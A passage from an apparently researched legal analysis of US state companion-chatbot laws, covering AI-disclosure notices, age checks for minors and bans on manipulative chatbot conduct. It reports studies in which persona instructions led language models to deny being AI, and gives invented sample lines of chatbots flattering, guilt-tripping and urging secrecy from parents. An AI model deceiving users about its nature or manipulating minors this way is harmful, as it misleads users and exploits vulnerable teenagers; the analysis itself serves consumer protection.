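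| Los Angeles, 1 January to 30 June 2027 | Apparently none | None |
| Los Angeles, from 1 July 2027 | Periodic notices at intervals that the operator chooses | None |

In the last period, the teenager can chat for four hours only if a parent has lifted the app's default time limits. If the app had no clear label, its operator would have to give the 40-year-old in Portland or Los Angeles one notice, but the statutes don't set a time for it.

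The statutes don't define when an interaction ends. Suppose both users stop for dinner at 20:00 and come back at 20:30. If their return starts a new interaction, the Seattle teenager gets notices at 18:00, 19:00, 20:30 and 21:30, and the adult gets them at 18:00 and 20:30. In New York City, both users would get only the 18:00 notice, because the operator has already given the day's opening notice and the three hours start again at 20:30. If dinner doesn't interrupt the interaction, New York's second notice is still due at 21:00.

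Oregon's wording avoids some of this uncertainty. It refers to "every three hours of interaction" and doesn't require the interaction to be continuous. The natural reading is that the operator adds up the time spent chatting, so the Portland teenager's break reminder would come at 21:30. On that reading, several short conversations totaling three hours could also trigger a reminder.

### Claims to be human or sentient

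A notice that a chatbot is not human is of little use if the chatbot later tells the user that it is a real person. For all users, Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from producing any other output that conflicts with the notice.

Washington's ban on output that contradicts the notice that a chatbot is not human has no exception for role-play. If an adult in Seattle asks the chatbot to play a human detective, and the detective mentions a childhood in Chicago, that output arguably conflicts with the notice. Because the statute requires only reasonable measures, a court might accept the output on the ground that an adult who asked for the role-play is not deceived by it, but an operator can't be certain that it will.

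The other states' bans on claims to be human apply to minor users. Oregon requires reasonable measures against statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they are talking to another person, including explicit claims to be "sentient or human". It also covers material misrepresentations about the chatbot's identity, capabilities or training data. California's SB 243 does not ban claims to be human, but Adam's Law will from July 2027, along with claims to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion.

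New York's Article 48 goes further by prohibiting outputs "suggesting" that the chatbot is a person or character who is human, alive or experiences human emotions. This prohibition doesn't have the "reasonable measures" qualification in the other three states' laws.

Suppose the character tells the 15-year-old, "I'm an AI, but I have real feelings." Washington's ban on claims to be human doesn't clearly cover this, because the character admits to being artificial. Adam's Law and Article 48 do cover it. Oregon's law probably does too, since having feelings is close to what people mean by sentience. However, the operator could argue that the sentence would not make anyone think of a human. If the character writes "I'm so happy for you!" after she passes an exam, only Article 48 is likely to be a problem, because the sentence, read literally, suggests a human emotion.

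The bans for minors also protect some adults. New York allows the features it bans for minors only when the operator has established that the user is an adult, so the 40-year-old is protected until the operator has done so. After that, the character may claim to be human between the notices at 18:00 and 21:00. Adam's Law similarly requires an operator that doesn't determine users' ages to apply the protections for minors to everyone.

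Stopping a companion chatbot from claiming to be human takes some work, because giving it a persona makes it less likely to disclose that it is AI. Gausen and colleagues asked six text models 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?" under 35 different instructions, and repeated each combination ten times. When the instructions only described a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the disclosure rate to below 50% in most models. When the instructions also told the model not to say that it was AI, the rate fell below 1.5% in every model.

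These figures overstate how often the models claimed to be human, because the researchers also counted evasive answers as failures. They also tested only single questions in English, on models such as GPT-4o that newer ones have replaced. Still, every companion app has a persona, so an operator in Washington can't assume the underlying model will answer honestly.

Adding an instruction to disclose may not be enough either. The researchers added the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked", but the disclosure rate stayed below 25% where the instructions also forbade disclosure. Few operators would forbid it, but users who write their own characters might, and the operator remains responsible for what those characters tell people in Washington. The researchers recommend training models to disclose and adding filters that check answers before users see them.

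### Do the notices help?

The notices are based on the idea that users will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it is not human. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives this idea some indirect support. In this 21-day experiment with 183 people, the chatbot's social effects depended on how human participants thought it was. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations instead of one-time disclosures.

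UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University. They argued that the evidence doesn't support the idea that reminders help. Several studies have shown that people in relationships with chatbots know the chatbot is not human and form strong attachments anyway. The two researchers add that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and won't judge or tease them. Confiding creates closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the bond.

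Users' accounts fit this argument. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who said they could speak openly because "there was no real person in the conversation who could judge me". *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the user grieved, despite knowing that it was not human. Such accounts show that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is not human, but they don't show how common this is.

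The best experiment on AI labels also found no effect, though it concerned political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk briefly to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 with it. The label didn't make people feel noticeably cooler towards the chatbot either, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 5.2 points on a 100-point warmth scale.

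Participants noticed the label, since 98% of those shown it remembered it. But it gave them little new information, because 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. This result would help an operator in California or Oregon argue that its chatbot doesn't mislead a reasonable person. The weak evidence that labels help may also matter if companies challenge the required notices under the First Amendment.

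A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including its aim to persuade and its orders to hide that aim. This halved the effect on opinions, to 6.3 points, and the group rated the chatbot about five points colder than the label-only group did. For a companion app, a comparable notice might tell users that the operator designed the character to keep them talking. None of the four states' notice rules requires this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants exchanged only a few messages, so it is unknown whether such a notice would work on someone who has talked to the same character for months.

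Studies of AI labels on emotional support give mixed results. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) cites several studies in which people were less satisfied with a reply, and found it less empathetic, when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In an experiment on relationship advice, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that such labels made no difference, but 31% of participants failed a recall check, so many may not have taken in the label. These findings are about readers who might otherwise have believed that a human wrote the text, but people who download a companion app don't usually believe that.

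In the most relevant study of minors, *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two short chats about a school problem. In one, the chatbot told the student that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it was supportive but said that AI doesn't experience feelings. On five-point scales, the adolescents rated the caring chatbot higher than the more factual one for emotional closeness (3.62 versus 2.83) and for how human it seemed (4.03 versus 3.30). They found the two about equally helpful.

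This is better evidence for the bans on claims to emotion than for the notices. The factual chatbot differed in its whole tone, so the statement about feelings may have contributed little. The adolescents also only read the chats. Two thirds of those who gave a preference chose the caring style, and 14% chose the factual one. Those who chose the caring style had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who chose the factual one. The teenagers legislators most want to protect may therefore like the required changes least, and some could move to apps that ignore the law.

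Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could do harm. A person who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel lonelier when a message points out that it isn't human. At the extreme, they fear, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person who died by suicide expressed in their last message. That message shows that the wish can occur, but not that a reminder causes it. The concern about loneliness applies to more people, since *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* notes that those who often turn to AI for emotional support tend to lack human support.

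None of the experiments described here tested notices that recur over hours or weeks, as Washington and New York require. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. Until such studies exist, the notices seem most likely to do little for the average companion user, who already knows that the chatbot is not human. They should be more useful to young children and to adults who are confused about this. They could also harm isolated users, but this is unproven.

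Break reminders have a different purpose, which is to reduce use. Two large experiments suggest that this aim is sensible. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study of 12,365 French adults, half of whom were asked to hold personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days. That half became lonelier than the other participants and spent less time with friends and family, although they presumably knew throughout that they were talking to AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week study of 981 people, those who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Neither study tested whether a reminder makes people stop.

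The three-hour interval may also miss many of the users at risk. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that frequency of use is a better sign of dependence than session length. If each visit counts as a separate interaction, a teenager in Los Angeles who opens the app twenty times a day for ten minutes at a time currently never gets a break reminder. In Portland she would get one after a total of three hours, if courts read Oregon's wording as adding visits together.

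Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do more harm in emotionally intense conversations, and they want researchers to find out when operators should pause them. Washington and New York don't allow a pause. If the Seattle teenager's hourly notice is due at 20:00, the operator must send it by then, even if she is telling the character that she has no friends. The operator may send it early, because the law sets only a maximum interval. Adam's Law requires reminders only "periodically", so an operator in Los Angeles could wait for a calmer point in the conversation.

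## How does a company have to find out that a user is a minor?

Washington's HB 2225, Oregon's SB 1546 and California's SB 243 don't require operators to ask how old their users are. Their protections for minors mostly depend on what the operator knows. Two newer laws change this from 1 January 2027. California's Adam's Law requires operators to establish each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. New York's Article 48 allows certain features only for users whom the operator has checked and found to be adults. California will usually accept an age that a parent enters on a phone, while New York requires independently tested methods and limits their error rates.

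### Knowledge and reason to believe

These rules apply under the same conditions as the notices for minors. Under California's SB 243, they apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. HB 2225 also covers chatbots "directed to minors", and in Oregon "reason to believe" that the user is a minor is enough. Neither Washington's law nor Oregon's defines these terms.

Suppose the 15-year-old enters 21 as her age when she signs up for the companion app. A week later she asks the character for help with tenth-grade biology homework. Most American tenth-graders are 15 or 16, but a 21-year-old could be helping a younger brother.

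Under SB 243, the operator can argue that it doesn't know she is a minor. The only age it has on file is 21, and probably no employee has read her message about homework. This argument is weaker if the app saved a note about the homework and the character asked the next day how it went, since the operator's own system has then used the information. SB 243 doesn't specify whether a company knows everything its software stores. The operator probably has the better case, because "knows" normally means actual awareness and one mention of homework proves little. Its case would be much weaker if the app had saved a message reading "I'm 15."

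The same arguments apply in Washington unless the chatbot is directed to minors. If the app's characters are high-school students and its advertisements run on channels for teenagers, a court could well find that the chatbot is directed to minors, and the user's claim to be 21 would no longer matter. *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, advises operators to apply the safeguards if they receive information about a minor's age or if their chatbot "could reasonably be construed" as aimed at minors.

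Oregon's SB 1546 can apply when an operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor, even if it isn't sure of the user's age. A single question about homework may not be reason enough, but several weeks of messages about teachers, lockers and a learner's permit probably are. The law doesn't require the operator to investigate, but an operator whose app stores such messages will struggle to show that it had no reason to believe the user was a minor.

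Reason Foundation (2026), a libertarian think tank, told Washington's legislators that HB 2225 pushes operators towards age verification, because heavier duties begin once an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. But the law could just as easily discourage operators from asking for birth dates, because an operator that knows less about its users has fewer duties, as long as its chatbot isn't directed to minors. That weakness is the best argument for the approach California and New York adopted in 2026.

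### The age signal under Adam's Law

Under Adam's Law, an operator that doesn't determine ages must apply the protections for minors to everyone. That is unattractive for a companion app, because the 40-year-old in Los Angeles would lose the character's memory and face a daily time limit. The operator could lift these defaults only if it had actual knowledge that the user was an adult. From 1 January 2027, operators must either determine ages or protect everyone, but the protections themselves don't begin until 1 July. Read literally, an operator that chooses to protect everyone has nothing to apply for the first six months.

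When an operator determines a user's age, it must start with the age signal under the Digital Age Assurance Act, a California law from October 2025 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1856 amended the act and became law on the same day as Adam's Law. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the amended text.

When someone sets up a phone, tablet or computer, the company behind the operating system, such as Apple or Google, must ask the account holder for the age or birth date of the device's main user. The account holder must be an adult or, for a child's device, a parent. The system turns the answer into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket, which the operating system or app store then provides. The developer may not request more information than it needs to comply with the law, or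 ask the user to change the age.

A developer that receives a signal legally has actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. It must treat that range as the main evidence of the user's age unless it has "internal clear and convincing information" that the user's age is different, in which case it must rely on that information.

If the 15-year-old's mother set up the phone and entered the right birth date, the app receives a signal that the user is 13 to 15. The girl's claim to be 21 doesn't override that signal, since it is hardly clear and convincing information. If the girl set up the phone herself and gave her age as 21 there too, the app receives a signal that she is an adult. The question about homework probably isn't strong enough to override it. If her mother holds the main account and states that the user of a subaccount is 15, that would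 be strong enough, because the Act gives that kind of information as an example.

The signal's accuracy therefore depends on the person who sets up the device. IEEE's *California's Online Age Verification Bill* notes that the Act doesn't require uploading identity documents or a biometric scan. The signal also describes the device's main user, so a teenager who borrows her father's tablet is identified as an adult. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for an erroneous signal. This should also help an operator sued under Adam's Law, although the Act doesn't mention such suits.

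Many phones won't send a signal at first. For devices set up before 2027, operating system companies have until the end of June 2027 to add a way to enter an age. Developers have the same deadline to request signals for most apps already on a device. The Act also exempts operating systems with open-source licences, which let anyone copy and modify the software.

### Web browsers and California's unfinished regulations

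The signal covers apps but not websites that people visit without ever using the app. If someone uses both the app and its website, the operator must apply what it learned from the signal on the website too. An earlier draft of AB 1856 would have required all browsers and websites to request users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized this expansion in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), and the final text omits it.

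Where an operator can't determine age from the signal, Adam's Law requires it to rely on the determination "made pursuant to" a provision of SB 976, California's 2024 law against addictive social media feeds. From 1 January 2027, that provision allows a platform to show such feeds without a parent's consent if it has "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. The determination could mean a check that a social media company has already carried out, but few companion apps would have access to one. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, take the more practical view that the chatbot operator must meet the same standard itself.

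California's attorney general has to define "reasonably determined" in regulations by 1 January 2027. His department, the California Department of Justice, proposed them on 15 May 2026. It was still reviewing public comments in late November (California Department of Justice, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)*, 2026). The Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review the regulations, so they will miss the deadline if it takes all of them. Until the regulations are final, operators will have only the phrase itself and a draft that could still change.

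Under the draft, a company could estimate a user's age from their face or behaviour, check a government identity document, use other verified information, or use cryptographic techniques that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), each method must be "reasonably effective" and testable. Neither a user's own statement nor a minimum age in the terms of service is enough.

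California would thus treat a teenager's false birth date differently depending on where she enters it. If she enters it while setting up a phone, the resulting signal counts as knowledge that she is an adult, whereas entering it on the chatbot's website has no legal effect. The difference makes sense when parents set up their children's phones, but it is hard to justify when teenagers set up their own.

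### New York's check before access

Under Article 48, an operator may offer a user in New York any of the listed unsafe features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. The New York State Senate's text defines a covered minor as a user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor.

This definition resembles SB 243's standard, but an operator that has never checked a user's age fails the condition about methods, so it can't offer the features to that user at all, even if it doesn't know the user is a minor. Actual knowledge matters mainly after the check. If a proper check mistakenly identifies the 15-year-old as an adult, the operator may treat her as one until it learns otherwise. If she then tells the character her real age, the operator probably has to switch the features off, though homework alone is weaker evidence that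 she is a minor. According to Kelley Drye's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe* (2025), the New York attorney general's 2025 proposed rules for social media counted a minor's own declaration as actual knowledge if the company could reasonably link it to the user.

An operator might argue, more literally, that a covered minor is someone it knows to be a minor, so it can "determine" that a user is not a covered minor merely by noting that it doesn't know the user is a minor. A court is unlikely to accept this, because the law's provision on methods calls for a determination of "minor or adult status".

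That provision allows an operator to rely on a user's own statement only if the user claims to be a minor. The reason is that a teenager gains access to the features by claiming to be 21, while an adult gains nothing by claiming to be 15. Users who say they are minors therefore don't have to provide evidence. By the same logic, an operator could hardly rely in New York on a phone signal for "18 or over" if the user entered the age themselves.

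The same user gets quite different treatment under the five laws:

| Law | When the protections for minors apply | User who claims to be 21 and mentions tenth-grade homework |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, until 31 December 2026 | When the operator knows the user is a minor | Probably counts as an adult |
| HB 2225 | When the operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Probably counts as an adult, unless the chatbot is directed to minors |
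| SB 1546 | When the operator knows or has reason to believe it | May count as a minor, and probably does after repeated mentions |
| Adam's Law, protections from 1 July 2027 | When the signal or another valid method indicates a minor, or the operator hasn't determined age | Depends mainly on the phone's signal or, without one, on another check |
| Article 48 | Until a permitted check shows an adult, and whenever the operator knows the user is a minor | Gets no restricted features before passing a check |

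Article 48 takes its permitted methods from the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on addictive social media feeds. Attorney General Letitia James released the final rules under that Act on 28 July 2026, but they take effect on 25 January 2027, more than three weeks after Article 48. The legislature therefore included a temporary standard, which requires a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. The operator must also offer a choice of methods, at least one of which works without government identification or lets the user remain anonymous to the operator.

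LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies have a general duty to offer a choice of methods, but that duty may be short-lived. Under the social media rules, a company that checks government identity documents must usually offer an alternative, but a company that uses only face estimation generally doesn't need a second method. The temporary standard applies while James's rules for chatbots "or" her rules for social media are not in effect. A court could read this as ending the standard on 25 January or as continuing it until she issues rules specifically for chatbots. An operator that offers two approved methods, including one without identity documents, is safe under either reading.

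### How many mistakes may a check make?

ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes the three kinds of method that James's rules recognise. Age estimation analyses a physical or behavioural trait, for instance in a selfie or a voice recording. Age inference uses verified information other than a stated age, such as the history of an email address. Age verification uses an identity document or an official record. An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year.

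The rules limit how often a method may mistake a minor for an adult. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the limits:

| Minor's age | Highest permitted share classified as adults |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

These are legal maximums, and products may do better or worse in practice. The certification reports will contain measured error rates, but, as Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* points out, the rules don't require anyone to publish them. So parents and researchers may never learn how often a particular app's check fails.

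The ceilings also apply to each method separately. Suppose an app lets users who fail one method try another, each method passes 15% of 17-year-olds as adults, and the two methods' errors are independent. About 28% of 17-year-olds would then pass as adults, although both methods meet the standard. For this reason, the Knight-Georgetown Institute wants future rules to test the whole system. Offering a choice of methods does help users who have no identity document.

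The ceilings exclude inconclusive results, which creates another gap. If every method a company offers gives an inconclusive result and the company doesn't otherwise know that the user is a minor, it may presume that the user is an adult. A 15-year-old could gain access this way without counting towards the 2% ceiling. Certification does test how often a method is inconclusive, so methods that rarely reach an answer should be easier to spot.

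New York does not set a similar limit on how many adults a check may wrongly reject, although users can appeal and certification must measure these errors. An operator that estimates age from faces can let fewer minors through by admitting only people who look at least 25. This will seldom affect 40-year-olds, but many 19-year-olds will have to appeal or provide other proof. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that the rules encourage companies to choose methods that shut out more adults.

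### The privacy objection

A company has to check adults' ages too in order to identify minors. These checks are more sensitive on companion apps than on most services, because the operator may also hold months of conversations about a user's health, marriage or sexuality. If it stores a passport photo with those conversations, a data breach could reveal whose they are. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites a breach at the chat service Discord as a recent example of the security risks of age checks on individual sites. In comments on California's SB 976, EFF (2025) called that law an unconstitutional restraint on all internet users' right to speak and read online.

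Article 48 forbids operators to use age assurance information for any purpose other than determining age, and requires them to delete it immediately after the attempt unless another law requires them to keep it. The social media rules require companies to keep a record of a user's age status, the method and the date for at least five years, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). Article 48 does not make clear whether that duty extends to chatbot operators. If it does, they would have to keep the result of an age check even after deleting the selfie used for it.

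California's draft also requires companies to collect as little data as possible and delete it promptly. It lets them use the data only to comply with SB 976, whereas the statute also permits its use for "another applicable law". FPF warned that this could create ambiguity. A company with both a social network and a chatbot might have to check the same person's age twice, so a rule meant to protect privacy would lead it to collect more data.

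Not every privacy group opposes age assurance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) praised California's draft as protecting both privacy and speech. In comments on New York's social media rules, EPIC (2025) had proposed turning restricted features off for everyone and checking age only when a user asks to turn them on. Article 48 and Adam's Law both allow this design. A general assistant could answer questions about tax or cooking without checking anyone's age, as long as it kept the restricted features off.

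The proposal helps less with a companion app, because the restricted features are much of the reason people use it. Nearly every adult would ask for the persona and the memory, so the operator would have to check nearly all of them. California's phone signal avoids most of that data collection, since the app receives only an age bracket, but it relies on whoever set up the phone to give the right age. New York's checks should stop more teenagers who lie about their age, but they also require more evidence from adults.

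## What may a chatbot not do with a minor?

In Washington and Oregon, a chatbot may act as a 15-year-old's friend, provided its operator takes reasonable measures against romance, emotional pressure and sexual content. From 1 July 2027, California will require similar measures and settings that only a parent can change, such as a limit of two hours a day. New York will go furthest by prohibiting operators, from 1 January 2027, from letting a chatbot even imply to a minor that it is their friend. New York's older law, Article 47, has no rules on conduct towards minors.

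### Washington's eight manipulative techniques

HB 2225 requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause a chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. It lists eight such techniques. The lines on the right are invented messages from the companion app's character to the 15-year-old.

| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | "Come and find me tonight if you feel sad again." |
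| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | "Nobody I talk to is as brilliant as you. Tell me more!" |
| Mimicking a romantic partnership or building romantic bonds | "I love being your boyfriend." |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account | "You're going already? I'll be so lonely." |
| Promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support | "Your friends don't understand you. I do." |
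| Encouraging a minor to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | "Let's not tell your mom about this." |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return frequently | "You don't need a break. Check in with me every hour." |
| Asking for gifts or purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship | "If you don't upgrade, we can't stay this close." |

The word "including" introduces the list of eight techniques, so other ways of keeping a minor attached can also violate the law.

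The bans on excessive praise, isolation and discouraging breaks apply to words "designed" to have a certain effect. Design can be hard to prove when a language model composes each sentence afresh. It is easy to prove if the operator's hidden instructions tell the character to praise users who seem about to leave. But if the model learned to flatter users in training, the operator could argue that nobody designed the praise to create attachment. A plaintiff could answer that a company makes a design choice when it sees that flattery keeps teenagers online and leaves it in place. The plaintiff's argument seems stronger, since accepting the operator's would excuse much of the flattery the legislature was worried about.

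None of the six statutes specifically prohibits an operator from making an adult feel guilty about logging off, once the operator has established the user's age where state law requires it.

### Oregon's and California's lists

Oregon's list is shorter. Its law requires reasonable measures against rewards or affirmations meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise a minor's time with the chatbot, including rewards on a variable schedule, which arrive unpredictably, like a slot machine's payouts. Suppose the app gives a teenager a gold heart after five messages one evening and after sixty the next. She can't tell when the next heart will come, so she has a reason to keep writing.

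California considered a similar rule for users of all ages. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes a draft that required reasonable steps to prevent variable rewards, but the final law doesn't include this requirement.

Oregon's rule on goodbyes resembles Washington's but also covers any other attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy when a minor wants to leave. Its rule on romance is less clear. SB 1546 lists simulated romantic interest, sexual innuendo and emotional dependence on the user as examples of statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to a human. An operator could argue that "I'm only an AI, but I'm in love with you" misleads nobody and is therefore legal. Legislators probably meant to cover every simulated declaration of love, because the examples would otherwise add little to the general rule.

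SB 1546 does not expressly ban encouraging secrecy, isolation or spending. If the character asks the teenager in Portland not to tell her mother about their conversations, the request violates the law only if it breaks another rule, for instance by simulating romance.

California's SB 243 restricts only a narrow range of sexual content. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" for a known minor, or from directly telling the minor to engage in such conduct. The rule does not cover a written sex scene with no picture and no such instruction. This gap also matters for general assistants. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to tighten the rule, quotes Sam Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would generate "erotica for verified adults".

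Adam's Law has a much longer list of 14 kinds of conduct. Its bans on discouraging breaks and on asking for money to maintain the relationship repeat Washington's wording almost exactly, but the first leaves out the word "designed". Praise violates the law if it is "disproportionate to the context", whatever its purpose. If the 15-year-old shares a first poem and the character calls her the greatest poet alive, nobody has to prove what the praise was meant to achieve.

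California's list also covers conduct that Washington's omits. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to drink alcohol, take narcotics or harm others. The chatbot may not claim to understand the child through a special relationship. It also may not try to diagnose or treat a health condition unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device.

However, Adam's Law may be narrower than HB 2225 on sexual content. It covers sexual abuse material, including sexual deepfakes, and "obscene matter" as defined in California's Penal Code, which must be patently offensive and lack serious value, among other things. A mildly sexual story could fall outside that definition, while Washington's rule extends to "suggestive dialogue". If the character flirts with the teenager in the story, California's separate ban on simulated romantic interest should apply.

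### New York's twelve unsafe features

Article 48 regulates features of the product. In the text that the New York State Senate passed, a feature is unsafe for minors if it does any of the following:

- suggests that the chatbot is human, alive or experiences human emotions
- states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- presents outputs as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals
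- flatters the user or engages in sycophancy
- raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
- uses health information or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
- deceives minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature
- simulates companionship or deceives minors in another way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
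- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourages secrecy, self-isolation or not seeking help
- optimises engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails
- produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

Several of these banned behaviours are part of ordinary conversation. If the teenager asks which of two poems the character prefers, "I like the second one" is a personal opinion, which is banned even when the user asks for it. "The second one has a stronger rhythm" is probably fine. A bot that introduces itself as a pupil's maths tutor implies a professional relationship. Article 48 doesn't define flattery, so it is unclear whether "Great question!" counts. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum criticised this kind of uncertainty.

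The ban on using old information removes much of what makes the app a companion. The character can't ask on Friday about the exam that the teenager was worried about on Thursday. The ban may even apply within a single evening. If she tells the character about a quarrel with her mother, stops for a half-hour dinner, and her return counts as a new session, the character can't use what she said unless she brings it up again.

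LaCasse reports that Governor Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health. The law restricts how a chatbot uses such information but doesn't ban storing it. It also has no exception for safety. If a teenager mentions self-harm on Monday, the law, read literally, prevents the chatbot from considering this when she asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are in a packet. Adam's Law avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information necessary to ensure a child's safety.

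The table compares the five laws that have rules on conduct towards minors. "No rule" means the law does not specifically address the subject.

| Conduct | HB 2225 | SB 1546 | SB 243, until 31 December 2026 | Adam's Law, from 1 July 2027 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | No mimicking a partner or building romantic bonds | No simulated romantic interest, or role-play of romance between adults and minors | No rule | No expressed or simulated romantic interest | No personal relationship of any kind, stated or implied |
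| Praise | No excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use | No rewards or affirmations meant to reinforce behaviour or prolong use | No rule | No praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Guilt at parting | No simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment | Much the same, plus other appeals to guilt or sympathy | No rule | No discouraging breaks or claiming to have emotions | No emotional appeals at any time |
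| Secrecy from parents | No encouraging minors to withhold information | No rule | No rule | No encouraging children to conceal use or evade parental controls | No encouraging secrecy about the conversations |
| Isolation | No promoting isolation or exclusive emotional reliance | No rule | No rule | No encouraging emotional reliance | No encouraging self-isolation |
| Memory | No rule | No rule | No rule | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16 | No use of health or personal matters from earlier sessions or over twelve hours old |
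| Spending | No requests framed as necessary to the relationship | No rule | No rule | Same as HB 2225 | No specific rule, but such a request implies a relationship |
| Sexual content | No explicit content or suggestive dialogue | No explicit images, innuendo or urging the minor to engage in sexual conduct | No explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct | No obscene matter or sexual abuse material | No output that is, describes or facilitates explicit conduct |

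### Reasonable measures or a flat ban

Washington, Oregon and California mostly require operators to take "reasonable measures" against the conduct in the table. Suppose the companion app's operator trains its model not to flirt with minors, filters the answers and tests the result every month, but the filter misses a line and the character tells the 15-year-old that it loves her. In Washington or Oregon, the operator can defend itself by showing that its precautions were reasonable. This would be much harder for a company that had never tested the character.

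New York's Article 48 has no such defence. It prohibits operators from providing the features to minors at all. The operator's best argument would be that one sentence of a kind its filters normally block isn't a "design feature". But the law covers design features that generate the listed outputs "at any point" in a conversation, so the attorney general could reply that a single output is enough.

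California's legislature debated the same choice in SB 300, which would have deleted "reasonable measures" from SB 243's rule on sexual content. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned of "a de facto strict liability regime", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. They argued that a single failure could make a company liable regardless of its safeguards, and that companies that tried hard would fare no better than those that did nothing. The committee responded that, if so, this raised significant questions about whether the products were safe for minors.

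New York applies the strict rule to sexual content and also to flattery and personal opinions. For sexual content, the rule gives companies a good reason to keep a product away from minors until it is reliable, but for flattery or personal opinions it would make them liable for sentences that do little harm on their own.

### Settings that only a parent can change

From July 2027, California's law also requires operators that admit minors to turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default. They must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. A parent whose account is linked to the child's can change each of these settings. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place.

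On that basis, the 15-year-old in Los Angeles has to stop at 19:00. Adam's Law doesn't set a minimum pause, so the app might let her start a new session straight away. In that case she reaches the daily limit at 20:00, halfway through her usual evening. The daily limit covers all companion chatbots under one operator's control, but she can spend the other two hours on a different company's app. In Seattle, Portland and New York City, the app can chat with a 15-year-old until 22:00, because none of those states' laws limits how long a minor can chat.

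The rules on memory are different for older teenagers. An app may let a 16-year-old reopen and continue a stored conversation, as long as it doesn't use such conversations to build a lasting profile of the teenager. It may also provide full memory by default if it has effective safeguards to keep memory from weakening its other protections. The law gives the example of a control that stops the chatbot from returning to topics the operator considers risky. An app may keep preferences, including educational settings, for users of any age, so a tutoring bot can remember that a pupil is working on fractions.

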